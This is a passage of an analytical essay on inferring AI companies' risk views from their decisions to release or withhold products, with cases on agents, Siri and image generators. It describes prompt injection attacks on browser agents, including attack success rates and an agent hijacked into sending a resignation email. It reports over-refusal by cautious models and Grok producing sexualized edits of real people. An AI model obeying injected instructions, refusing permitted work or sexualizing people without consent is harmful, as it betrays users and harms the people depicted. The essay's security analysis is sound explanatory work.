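- let everyone download it now with minimal restrictions

Withholding a model affects three groups differently. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, can steal the model, train a copy on its outputs or use a foreign release. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software, often lack those options. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get.

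Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant chance per unit of time, and that neither group's success affects the other's. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). On average, an immediate release would add that same share of the model's usefulness for the group at that date, because in the remaining cases the group would already have a substitute.

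In Commey's illustrative baseline, adversaries need about 1.05 years on average (λ = 0.95) and defenders about 1.43 years (λ = 0.70). After one year, the chance that a group still has no substitute is:

- adversaries: e^(−0.95) = 39%
- defenders: e^(−0.70) = 50%

If the model is equally useful to both groups, releasing it adds more to the defenders' expected capability than to the adversaries'. More generally, Commey's main result is that withholding gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. If defenders find substitutes faster, release can favor the adversaries. When adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, release adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' expected capability after a year as to the defenders'.

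A rival's release raises these rates. If it cut the adversaries' average wait to three months (λ = 4), the chance that they still had no substitute after a year would fall from 39% to about 2%. Withholding would then do almost nothing to stop them, however dangerous the company thought the model was. Giving defenders an early copy might not help much either. If defenders took two years on average to put protections in place, a one-year head start would give them only an 11% chance of doing so before the adversaries caught up.

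None of this proves that release is better, because opportunistic attackers may have no substitute, and withholding can still stop them. Commey compared the policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and controlled access was best in 18% of them. That share rose from 2.5% when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range to 38% when it was in the highest quarter. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. Controlled access was best in 8% of cases with narrower ranges and 32% with wider ones.

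Nobody has measured how quickly real adversaries and defenders find substitutes. In the nearest evidence Commey cites, the UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that the best downloadable models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months in 2025. Adversaries may need more or less time, but a company that expects a downloadable equivalent within half a year has less reason to withhold its model than one that expects to stay ahead for three years.

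Commey ranks policies by their benefit to society, but a company can rank them differently. Controlled access protects subscription revenue and brings in usage data even when it doesn't delay attackers, while an open release can undercut a competitor's paid product.

### The unilateralist's curse

Once one company releases a product, the restraint of the others matters less. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the resulting problem the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning parties can each take an action alone, and each judges its value separately, the action happens more often than it should because it takes only one party being too optimistic.

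Suppose a product is unsafe, and five companies each have a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one releases it is 67%. With ten companies it would be 89%. This assumes that the companies make their mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same flawed test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a release would be only 20%.

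An outsider who knows only that some company sells the product has therefore learned very little about its safety. Suppose the companies would also judge a safe product correctly 80% of the time. At least one of the five would then release a safe product almost always and an unsafe one 67% of the time, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 in favor of safety. Knowing that exactly one company released the product and four decided against it would give the outsider much stronger evidence. The chance of that pattern is 41% if the product is unsafe and 0.6% if it is safe, a ratio of 64 in favor of danger.

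The four companies that decided against release are easy to miss, since a company that builds something and doesn't announce it leaves no public record. The company that did release may have done so because it had the most to gain or gave the least weight to other people's losses, not because it was the most optimistic.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended that anyone in this position take the others' restraint into account before acting alone. A company that follows this advice might withhold a product that its own tests suggest is safe. This is prudent, but outsiders can then no longer infer what the company's tests found from its decision.

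### Companies that copy each other

In 1992, economists published two similar models of how people learn from each other's decisions. Abhijit Banerjee described herd behavior, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described what they called informational cascades. In both models, people act in turn and see what earlier people did, but not the private information behind it. It can then be rational for someone to ignore their own information and copy the earlier decisions.

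Suppose a product is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and each company has a private test that is right 80% of the time. Companies A and B both get "dangerous" results and withhold the product. Company C gets a "safe" result, but it can infer A's and B's results from their decisions, and two results outweigh one, so it withholds too. C would have withheld whatever its own test showed, so company D learns nothing from C's decision. D faces the same choice C did and also withholds, as does E.

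An outsider now sees five companies holding back. How much evidence of danger this provides depends on how they reached their decisions:

| How the five companies decided | Likelihood ratio in favor of danger | Chance that the product is dangerous, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Each relied on its own test | 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 | 99.9% |
| A and B relied on their own tests, and the others followed | 4 × 4 = 16 | 94% |
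| A relied on its own test, and the others copied A | 4 | 80% |

If four companies copy the first company's decision, their decisions give no further evidence about the risk. In the cascade, C believes that the product is dangerous, and an outsider can correctly infer that belief from C's decision. But the outsider would be wrong to treat C's belief as further evidence of the danger, because C got it from A and B.

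Cascades can just as easily lead companies to release, with each reassured by the releases before it. They rest on so little information that one published test result or well-documented accident can reverse them. If several companies change course within weeks of a single event, they probably had little independent evidence before it.

Companies also copy each other for reasons unrelated to evidence of danger. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have said this. He sees this as a way to spread good conduct, and it may well be, but a precaution that spreads through hiring is better evidence of the market for engineers than of what each company's tests found. GovAI notes that many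 companies modeled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's, and worries that they will now follow it in weakening their commitments.

### Putting the decisions in order

Before comparing companies, an outsider should list their decisions by date and note what rivals had already done. Here is an invented record for four companies that all had a working voice tool by January:

| Month | Decision | Already on sale | What it suggests |
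|---|---|---|---|
| January | A withholds | Nothing | A's own reasons, which may include its view of the risk |
| March | B releases | Nothing | B accepts the risk, but may be the most optimistic company or the one with the most to gain |
| April | C releases | B's tool | Little about how dangerous C thinks such tools are |
| May | D withholds | B's and C's tools | Unusual concern, imitation of A or a lack of customers left to win |
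| June | A releases | B's and C's tools | Little about whether A has changed its mind |

The decisions of A in January and B in March deserve the most weight, because neither company could point to a rival's product or copy a rival's release. They still need to be checked for whether the tool worked, what the lawyers advised and what the company stood to gain. D's decision is harder to interpret. The tools already on sale reduce the harm D would add, so if D is holding back out of concern for other people, that concern must be strong. But B and C may have taken most of the customers, which would leave D with less to gain from a release.

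The relevant date is when the company made its decision, which can be months before the public hears of it. A company may also react to a launch it expects. Anthropic's old clause, for example, applied to a competitor that was only "on track to imminently pass" a threshold. Where the dates are clear, early decisions should count for more than decisions the same companies made after chatbots became widespread. One such early decision was Anthropic's delay of its first Claude model in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

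## Agent features: telling caution from a product that is not ready

A reader assessing a withheld product should first check whether the company could have released it. In the earlier example with 300 companies, the chance that a product's maker had judged the risk high rose from 48% to 77% once we knew the product was ready to launch.

AI agents are a good case for practicing this check. Between 2024 and 2026, several companies announced, postponed and released agents that could browse the web or control a computer. Outsiders guessed at the companies' reasons, and the companies later published test results and explanations that help readers judge those guesses.

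### Evidence that the company could have released it

A working demonstration shows that the company has built a feature, but not how often the feature works. If it succeeds two times in three, a team that films it three times has a 96% chance of at least one clean take (1 − (1/3)³). A report that the company's own staff use the product for everyday work is better evidence, because they also encounter the failures that a demonstration can leave out.

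Benchmark results give a success rate on a fixed set of tasks. They are most useful when a company's rival has already released a product with a lower score, since the company then can't easily argue that its own product was too weak to sell. But companies often publish scores only at launch, so outsiders may not know how good a product was in the months before.

The date of a later release also helps distinguish caution from a product that was not ready. A company that follows a rival within weeks must have already done most of the work, while one that takes two years and rebuilds the product in between probably lacked the capability at first. The changes made during the wait can be more informative than its length. New confirmation steps and attack detectors suggest that safety concerns delayed the release, while a new design that gets more requests right suggests that the earlier version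 did not work well enough.

Staff accounts can describe the decision itself, but their value depends on who is speaking and to whom. A manager explaining a delay to colleagues has less reason than a spokesperson to make it look good. An anonymous engineer may know one team's problem in detail without knowing why the leadership chose a particular date.

A company may also hold back a product that works because it costs too much to run. Outsiders can look for signs of this in prices, usage caps and who gets access first. A company that offers an agent only to subscribers on an expensive plan may want few users while it watches for attacks, or it may lack the computers to serve more. People also debated the second explanation when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview.

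### What "not reliable enough" can mean

An agent's mistakes can be harder to undo than a chatbot's bad answers, because the agent may have already acted, for example by sending an email. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test of the company's web agent, Operator, on 100 everyday tasks without safeguards. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were irreversible or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

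Thirteen errors in 100 tasks is a quality problem, because people won't rely on an assistant that gets things wrong so often. The medication reminder is also a safety problem. OpenAI responded by making Operator ask for confirmation before actions such as purchases, and it says this cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. Confirmations don't make an agent more capable, so this fix suggests OpenAI was concerned about harm as well as the success rate.

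Safety measures can make a product worse. OpenAI tuned Operator to be especially cautious, and on one test it refused 45% of the requests it should have accepted. GPT-4o, the chatbot model it was built on, refused 10%.

If a company says only that its agent isn't reliable enough, an outsider can ask whether it would have released an agent that failed just as often but harmlessly. If so, safety concerns stopped the release. If not, the agent's poor quality was enough to stop the release, however dangerous the company thought the agent was.

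Prompt injection is a different kind of reliability problem because it involves an attacker, who hides instructions in content an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of the user. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* explains that this is possible because outside text can reach the model in the same stream as the user's instructions. The damage depends on what the agent can see and do. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, calls the most dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out.

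An agent can do well on ordinary tasks and still be easy to attack. Benchmarks measure average performance, whereas an attacker looks for one approach that works and repeats it. A high score may therefore show that a company had a useful agent to sell without showing that the agent was safe.

### Why OpenAI's agent came after Anthropic's

On October 22, 2024, Anthropic released computer use, which lets its Claude models operate a computer by reading screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) presented it as a public beta, a test version for developers. OpenAI released Operator three months later, on January 23, 2025, at first only to US subscribers on its Pro plan (OpenAI, *Introducing Operator*, 2025).

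Shortly before that launch, the news site The Information reported that prompt injection was behind the delay. According to Landymore's summary of the report for Futurism, *There’s a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered “Agents”*, some OpenAI employees were taken aback by Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude, since the company had acknowledged the danger and then mainly advised developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data.

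OpenAI may not have had a finished product in October, so Anthropic's earlier launch doesn't clearly show that it was willing to ignore a danger that worried OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Nears Launch of AI Agent Tool to Automate Tasks for Users* (2024) reported on November 13 that OpenAI's leaders had just told staff they planned to release Operator in January. One source described a browser tool as the agent project "nearest completion", which implies that it was still incomplete three weeks after Anthropic's launch. OpenAI met its January date, so if prompt injection delayed Operator, either the delay came before November or the plan already allowed time for the problem.

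By January, performance was probably no longer the obstacle. The OSWorld benchmark tests whether a model can complete tasks in ordinary computer programs. People complete about 70–75% of them. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* reported a score of 14.9% at launch and called the feature slow and often error-prone. OpenAI reported 38.1% for the model behind Operator. OpenAI could therefore have released a much weaker agent and still matched Anthropic's, but it didn't publish what its agent would have scored in October.

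OpenAI also did safety work that takes time. Its staff first attacked a version with no safeguards, then added protections and gave the agent to outside testers in 20 countries. This work makes the reported explanation credible, but it doesn't show how long the work delayed the launch, since engineers could have been improving the agent in the meantime. The three-month gap probably came from both development and caution, but outsiders can't determine how much each contributed.

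What OpenAI offered developers is a clearer sign of delay. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, the January plan included access through the company's programming interface, which lets developers build the agent into their own products. OpenAI didn't provide this until March 11, and then only to selected developers. It explained that a successful prompt injection could do more damage outside a browser, where the agent might control a whole computer. But it also cited the 38.1% score as a sign that the model was not yet highly reliable at such tasks, so even here safety and quality were both obstacles.

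### What each company said about the risk

| | Anthropic's computer use, October 2024 | OpenAI's Operator, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First users | Developers | US consumers on the Pro plan |
| OSWorld score | 14.9% | 38.1% |
| Did the company warn of prompt injection? | Yes | Yes |
| Attack rate in the launch documents | None in the launch post | 62% without protections, 23% for the final model |
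| Main protections | Training against attacks, and advice to developers | Training, an attack monitor, confirmations and a refusal to do banking |

Both companies said that an attacker could trick their agent, and neither claimed to have solved the problem. They could have disagreed about how often attacks would succeed, but we can't tell from the published figures. OpenAI tested its model on 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions. Extra written instructions cut the rate of successful attacks from 62% to 47%, and further training brought it down to 23%. Staff reviewed the remaining failures by hand and found only one truly concerning case, which a separate monitor caught. Anthropic published no rate of its own. Even if it had, attacks chosen because they had worked on OpenAI's model would reveal little about Claude.

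The two companies were also exposing different people to risk. Willison (2024) quotes Anthropic advising developers to run computer use on a separate virtual machine, limit its access to sensitive data and keep a human in the loop. OpenAI was selling to consumers who would use Operator to shop and read their email. An attack that may achieve nothing on an isolated test machine could expose years of correspondence in a personal email account. The companies could therefore reasonably have taken different precautions even if they estimated the same attack rate and were equally concerned for users.

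Anthropic also argued that releasing early was probably safer. Its models at the time needed only its second level of safeguards, and it preferred to deal with the problems of computer use then rather than add the ability later to a much more dangerous model. An outsider who read the early release as indifference to risk would have missed this argument, though the argument also suits a company that wants to be first.

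The evidence fits a disagreement about precautions better than one about whether the danger was real. The critics at OpenAI apparently thought advice to developers wasn't enough. They may have expected developers to ignore it, which is a factual judgment, or they may have thought a company shouldn't leave that much risk to its customers. They also worked for a competitor, and OpenAI's leaders may not have shared their views.

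Within a year, the two companies' positions had reversed. In August 2025, Anthropic limited a new browser agent to 1,000 subscribers because of prompt injection. In October, while that agent was still in a limited preview, OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent that could act in accounts where the user was logged in. *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's security chief calling prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". Anyone who had decided in January that OpenAI was simply the more cautious company would have expected Anthropic to release its agent more widely.

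Outsiders can also check a company's claims once a product is released, as Willison did with Atlas. OpenAI said the agent would pause on sensitive sites if the user looked away. When Willison tried this on GitHub, where programmers store code, and on a banking site, the agent kept going.

### What the published attack rates show

Anthropic's browser agent is a better example of withholding for safety than Operator, because there is more evidence that the agent worked. *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, which announced the August 2025 trial, said that Anthropic staff were already using early versions to manage calendars, draft emails and handle expense reports. It also said that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them, and that Anthropic wanted to get these figures much closer to zero before a wider release.

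Because Anthropic stated this condition in advance, outsiders could compare later releases with it:

| Date | Model and test | Attacks that succeeded without safeguards | With safeguards | Who could use the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot version, 123 test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% | 1,000 subscribers on the Max plan |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5, an automated attacker with 100 tries per setting | 8.0% | 1.4% | All Max subscribers |
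| 2026 | Opus 5, stronger attacks from professional testers | 3.8% | 0% | Subscribers on every paid plan |

Access widened as the rates fell, as an outsider would expect if prompt injection had been the real obstacle. This isn't conclusive, because the agent's general quality was presumably improving too, and a company short of computing capacity would also start with a small group on an expensive plan. But a measurable condition that a company sets beforehand and then acts on is much better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards.

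Attack rates mean little on their own because they depend heavily on how good the attackers are. The table's rates are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's limit for a release to all Max subscribers lay somewhere between 11.2% and 1.4%. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026) reports that Anthropic later tried its newer, stronger attacks on Opus 4.5, the model it had released to Max subscribers. With the best safeguards available in November 2025, 16.7% of the attacks succeeded, about 12 times the rate Anthropic had published at the time. Changes in how it ran and graded the tests may explain part of the difference. Outsiders therefore shouldn't compare rates from different tests as if they measured the same thing.

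Even a low attack rate can mean many victims if a product has enough users. If each user met one attack, an 11.2% success rate among 1,000 users would mean about 112 successful attacks, while a 1.4% rate among a million users would mean 14,000. When Anthropic opened the agent to all Max subscribers, it said that a 1% attack rate "still represents meaningful risk", so its decision to release the agent didn't mean it considered the agent safe.

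Anthropic also did not apply one limit to all its products, and with the same information it accepted more risk in one than in another. In August 2025, as Anthropic acknowledged, attacks succeeded more often against computer use than against the new browser agent with its safeguards. Yet developers could already use computer use, while nearly all consumers had to wait for the browser agent. This makes it more plausible that Anthropic and OpenAI had differed over who should use an agent and how, rather than over how easily attackers could fool one.

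Willison (2025) looked at the same figures and called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". He had trouble imagining when it would be a good idea to release such an agent without completely reliable protection. He and Anthropic agreed on the number, so their disagreement was about how much risk to accept.

OpenAI has published less that outsiders can use. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an AI system that OpenAI trained to attack its own browser agent, and which found a new class of successful attacks. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI retrained the agent, strengthened other safeguards and updated Atlas for everyone. It gave no attack rate and wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

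Without a rate, outsiders can't tell whether Atlas was safer or more dangerous than Anthropic's agent. OpenAI knew of serious attacks and kept the product available while it fixed them. This suggests that OpenAI accepted the remaining risk, but it isn't evidence that the company thought the risk was small.

Defenses have since improved a lot. Anthropic retired its original browser test because no attack succeeded against its newest models, even without the extra safeguards. On the stronger test, with safeguards, the attack success rate was 0% against Opus 5 and 0.3% against Fable 5. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 lists resistance to prompt injection as the model's largest gain in agent safety. The Decoder reports that in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers still succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous Opus model. A company that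 withholds a browser agent today therefore needs a different explanation from one that did so in early 2025, when defenses were much weaker.

### Apple's postponed Siri features

In June 2024, Apple announced a more personal version of its voice assistant, Siri. It would draw on a user's messages and other data, understand what was on the screen and take actions inside apps. In March 2025, Apple said the features would take longer than expected and that it anticipated releasing them "in the coming year".

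Willison (2025) had "a hunch" that Apple's delay might relate to security. An assistant that reads private data, acts on the user's behalf and receives messages from strangers would be an ideal target for prompt injection, which nobody had solved. The guess was reasonable. It explained why Apple would be afraid to release the features, but not whether Apple had a version good enough to release.

Six days later, Willison (2025) quoted a report by the journalist Mark Gurman on a leaked Apple staff meeting. Robby Walker, an executive in charge of Siri, had told colleagues that Apple delayed the features because of quality problems, and that the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. Walker added that competitors might have launched them in the same state or worse. Willison called that failure rate unacceptable for a consumer product and suggested that small models running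 on a phone were harder to make reliable.

Apple's later accounts were consistent with this. In June 2025, its software chief, Craig Federighi, insisted that the 2024 demonstration had shown "real working software" (quoted in Tsai, 2025, *Apple's Spin on AI and iPadOS Multitasking*). He told Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* that Apple had spent months improving that first version before concluding that its design could never reach the quality customers expected. A year later, Mike Rockwell, who had taken over Siri, said Apple had rebuilt the assistant from the ground up, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*.

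Apple released the new Siri to the public as a beta on September 14, 2026, with the personal context, screen awareness and app actions it had promised, according to iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context, Onscreen Awareness* (2026). The release came 27 months after the first announcement. Apple added more languages in October.

Walker's explanation is the strongest evidence against the prompt injection theory. He gave it privately, to people who had worked on the product and would have known if it was false, and it included an embarrassing number. Apple's decision to replace the whole design is also consistent with the product often failing at ordinary requests. The public interviews are weaker evidence, because Apple sells its devices partly on privacy and would have been reluctant to discuss a security weakness either way.

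The eventual release also counts against the theory, but only modestly. Scientific American pointed out in June 2026 that prompt injection was still a threat to the new Siri in principle, so Apple evidently didn't insist on a complete solution. But Apple had gained more than a year to add protections, and by then it was taking the threat seriously. According to NowSecure (2026), a mobile security company, Apple warned at its 2026 developer conference that language models can be tricked, and used Willison's "lethal trifecta" to explain the danger. It told developers that only fixed rules, which don't depend on a model's judgment, could guarantee security. None of this shows how Apple had rated the risk in March 2025.

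Prompt injection was probably not the main reason for the delay, because Apple had a sufficient reason without it. Suppose the probability that Apple would postpone a feature that failed this often was 95% if it had no security worries and 99% if it did. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.04, so the delay should raise a 50% belief that Apple was worried to only 51%. Apple may well have feared prompt injection in March 2025, but the delay is almost no evidence that it did.

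## Image generation: telling a risk judgment from fear of the law

Once an outsider knows that a company had a working product, the next thing to check is its liability exposure. A company may hold a product back because it expects the product to hurt people or because it expects lawsuits.

Image generators, which make or edit pictures from written instructions, are a good case for practicing this check. Since 2022, companies have blocked and unblocked much the same abilities, under laws that differ between countries and have changed several times.

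### Where legal risk and harm overlap

The two worries are related because a company normally pays damages only if its product hurts someone. If courts would make the company pay for a share s of the harm to other people (E), its own loss (L) in the release rule is at least s × E. A company that expects more harm should therefore expect to pay more, so even a decision its lawyers made can be some evidence of danger.

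Other legal costs have little or nothing to do with injury. A company that offers a banned product owes a fine even if nobody misuses it. A photographer can sue a company for training on their pictures, even if the generator never produces anything harmful.

| Legal exposure | When the company pays | What withholding suggests about expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Damages for injury | A victim sues and wins | The company expects some harm, or expects courts to blame it for a large share |
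| A duty to reduce risk | A regulator finds the safeguards inadequate | The company may doubt its safeguards |
| Copyright or data protection | It used pictures or personal data unlawfully | Almost nothing |
| An outright ban | It offers the product at all | Nothing |

### Comparing what a company offers in different countries

The best test is to compare countries. If a company sells a product in one country and withholds it in another, the law is the most likely reason, because the product and the people assessing it are the same. If the company withholds the product everywhere, including where it is lawful, the company probably has another reason.

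Suppose a company has built a photo editor that can change the clothes of real people. It expects a net gain of $5 million in each of two countries. It sees a 10% chance of widespread abuse, which would do $100 million of harm in either country, and it gives other people's losses one-tenth weight. Courts in the strict country would make it pay for 60% of the harm, and courts in the lenient country for 5%. Its expected losses are:

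- strict country: 10% × ($60 million + 0.1 × $100 million) = $7 million
- lenient country: 10% × ($5 million + 0.1 × $100 million) = $1.5 million

The company withholds the editor in the strict country and sells it in the lenient one, although it expects the same harm in both. An outsider who looked only at the strict country might report that the company considers the editor too dangerous to sell.

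Together, the two decisions still bound the company's estimate of the chance of abuse. Withholding the editor in the strict country implies an estimate above 5/70, or 7%, and selling it in the lenient country implies one below 5/15, or 33%. If the strict country banned such editors outright, the lower bound would disappear, because the company would withhold the editor there even if it saw no danger.

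The test can mislead in both directions. A company may follow the strictest country's law everywhere because one version is cheaper to maintain, or because users can get around a country block with software that disguises their location. Some legal risks, such as copyright claims, exist almost everywhere, so a company that fears them might withhold a product worldwide. A company might also skip a country for reasons unrelated to its laws, such as a small market or a product that works badly in the local language.

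In February 2024, Google added image generation to its chatbot, now called Gemini, in most countries but not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Google had no obvious reason to think the tool more dangerous to Europeans, so Europe's stricter rules are the most likely explanation. Three weeks later, Google imposed a worldwide pause on Gemini's images of people, and Europe's rules don't explain that decision.

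### Why the limits changed between 2022 and 2025

The dates of a company's decisions help too. If a company changes its limits while the law stays the same, a change in the law can't be the reason.

| Date | What the company did | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | OpenAI gave a small group access to its generator DALL-E 2, but blocked uploads of realistic faces | Outside experts had tested it for misuse |
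| May 2022 | Google announced a generator called Imagen and released neither the code nor a demo | OpenAI had shown DALL-E 2 |
| August 2022 | Stability AI let anyone download Stable Diffusion, with a filter that users could remove | Larger companies had kept similar models closed |
| September 2022 | OpenAI let users upload and edit faces | It had improved its filters, and Stable Diffusion had been out for four weeks |
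| February 2024 | Google paused Gemini's images of people | Users had mocked its historical errors |
| March 2025 | OpenAI loosened ChatGPT's image rules | It had built a new image model, and some rivals had fewer limits |

Google's stated reasons for withholding Imagen were about harm to people. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), which introduced the model, warns that training on web data risks reproducing stereotypes and hurting groups that already face discrimination. It calls for solutions before such models go into public products, and admits that the researchers did not "directly address these challenges". Google withheld Imagen everywhere, and biased pictures were not generally illegal, so by the country test the stated reason is a more likely explanation than fear of a particular country's law.

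But the test can't rule out fear of copyright suits. In early 2023, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain and the United States over its training data, and Google's lawyers could have foreseen such cases. Google also had more to lose, since its parent company made a profit of about $60 billion in 2022, while Stability AI was a start-up. The same law can therefore expose two companies to very different liability, so Stability AI's release doesn't show that it saw less danger than Google did.

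Google's later conduct is better evidence that its concern was real. By 2024, it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, which addressed the problem the Imagen paper had named. The tuning went wrong when users asked for historical scenes, and Gemini drew Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War. Google acknowledged that it had not accounted for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong. Fear of embarrassment could also have motivated the tuning, but a company worried only about copyright would have had no reason to do it.

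Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people after criticism. No law required historically accurate pictures, and Google presumably hadn't considered the feature dangerous, since it had already released it. When Gemini began generating images of people again in August 2024, Google still blocked photorealistic images of identifiable people and all images of minors. Those limits could reflect a risk judgment or fear of the law, since such images can hurt people and lead to lawsuits.

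OpenAI had some evidence of low misuse before it relaxed its limits on faces. In May 2022, it reported that its systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the pictures users downloaded or shared, and that human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations, or fewer than 2 in every 10,000 pictures. But OpenAI had approved these early users and its filters limited what they could make, so the figure didn't measure what the general public would do.

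In September, OpenAI said it was allowing face editing because its filters had improved. The release of Stable Diffusion is another possible explanation. Anyone with a suitable computer could now edit faces without a filter, so OpenAI's block prevented less harm and lost it more customers. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart, because either would have led OpenAI to make the change that month.

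### How OpenAI explained its looser rules

In March 2025, OpenAI's head of model behavior published a candid account of how the company sets such limits. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025) describes a shift from refusing whole categories of requests to preventing specific real-world harms. ChatGPT would draw public figures unless they asked OpenAI to exclude them, and it could show hate symbols in some educational or cultural settings. OpenAI kept stronger protections for people under 18.

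Jang's two main reasons are that OpenAI had better technical means of separating harmful requests from harmless ones, and that it had come to think it undervalued what users lose when a model refuses. Jang acknowledges that broad restrictions "always feel safest (and easiest!)" and describes staff asking themselves whether their discomfort with a picture came from personal taste or from the potential for harm. Because it lacked clear guidelines, the model had previously refused requests to make a person in a picture look heavier.

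This matters when interpreting a blocked feature, because some of the model's old refusals evidently reflected discomfort, convenience or a lack of clear guidelines more than any estimate of harm. Fear of the law doesn't explain the change well either, because drawing public figures by default exposes a company to more complaints, and a company guided mainly by its lawyers would have asked for their permission first.

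Jang presents no figures showing that the old rules had prevented less harm than OpenAI expected. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* notes that rivals such as xAI imposed fewer restrictions, which may have pushed OpenAI to loosen its own. The change suggests that OpenAI had come to value permissiveness more, but not necessarily that it thought the danger had fallen.

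### What xAI allowed and other companies blocked

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and owned the social network X, where Grok has a public account. In December 2025, X let anyone with an account use Grok to edit pictures that other people had posted. Users began asking it to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly.

*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that the largest AI companies had typically set strict limits on creating or editing such pictures. xAI differed by making it easy to sexualize a real person's photograph without consent and then spread the result on a large social network. Tolerating sexual material did not alone set xAI apart, since OpenAI had also announced plans to allow sexual text for adults.

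Two groups estimated the number of images. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used data from an analytics company and found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They ran 525,000 of the images through one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. At least 41% were probably sexualized images of women, which implies about 1.8 million of the 4.4 million.

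The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. Its researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images, and their AI tool classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualized. They found 101 that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000.

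The sample was large enough that chance added little error to the overall total. For the images of children, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The two totals differ mainly because the center counted men and children as well as women, and its definition covered anyone in swimwear or underwear.

Neither total is a count of victims. The Center for Countering Digital Hate says it did not examine the users' requests or the original photographs, so it could not tell how many people had consented or how many of the photographs were already sexualized. But if only one in ten images in the lower estimate showed a real person who had not consented, that would still be 180,000 images in nine days.

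### What the objections inside X and xAI show

Siddiqui and colleagues report that X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, and that these might break the law. The warning combined concern about harm with concern about the law, because the harm they described was also a crime. xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at rivals. One person who worked on the image generator had since the spring often seen requests to undress someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

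The release therefore shows that the people in charge went ahead despite warnings, not that everyone at X and xAI thought the feature was safe. They may have disagreed with the safety staff about how likely the harm was, or cared less about it. In The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, a former employee says that Musk saw safety measures as censorship and pushed for a less restricted model. Former employees may hold grudges, but this account is consistent with the small safety team and the ignored warnings.

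xAI also had a lot to gain. Average daily downloads of the Grok app rose 72% in the first 19 days of January compared with the same period in December, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. In June, Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, relayed a report that sexual and other adult uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. With that much at stake commercially, xAI's release threshold could have been high, so its decision to release says little about how likely it thought abuse was.

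xAI's legal exposure was large too, and it did not prevent the release. SpaceX, another Musk company, bought xAI early in 2026 and later filed to sell shares to the public. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that the filing mentioned possible lawsuits and loss of access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past". Companies list many risks in such filings without expecting all of them to happen.

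Money a company has set aside is a better guide, because US accounting rules require a provision when a loss is probable and the company can estimate it. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* puts SpaceX's litigation provision at $530 million as of December. The complaints about Grok account for only part of that sum, so outsiders can't tell how much xAI expected to pay over the images.

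### What xAI restricted after governments acted

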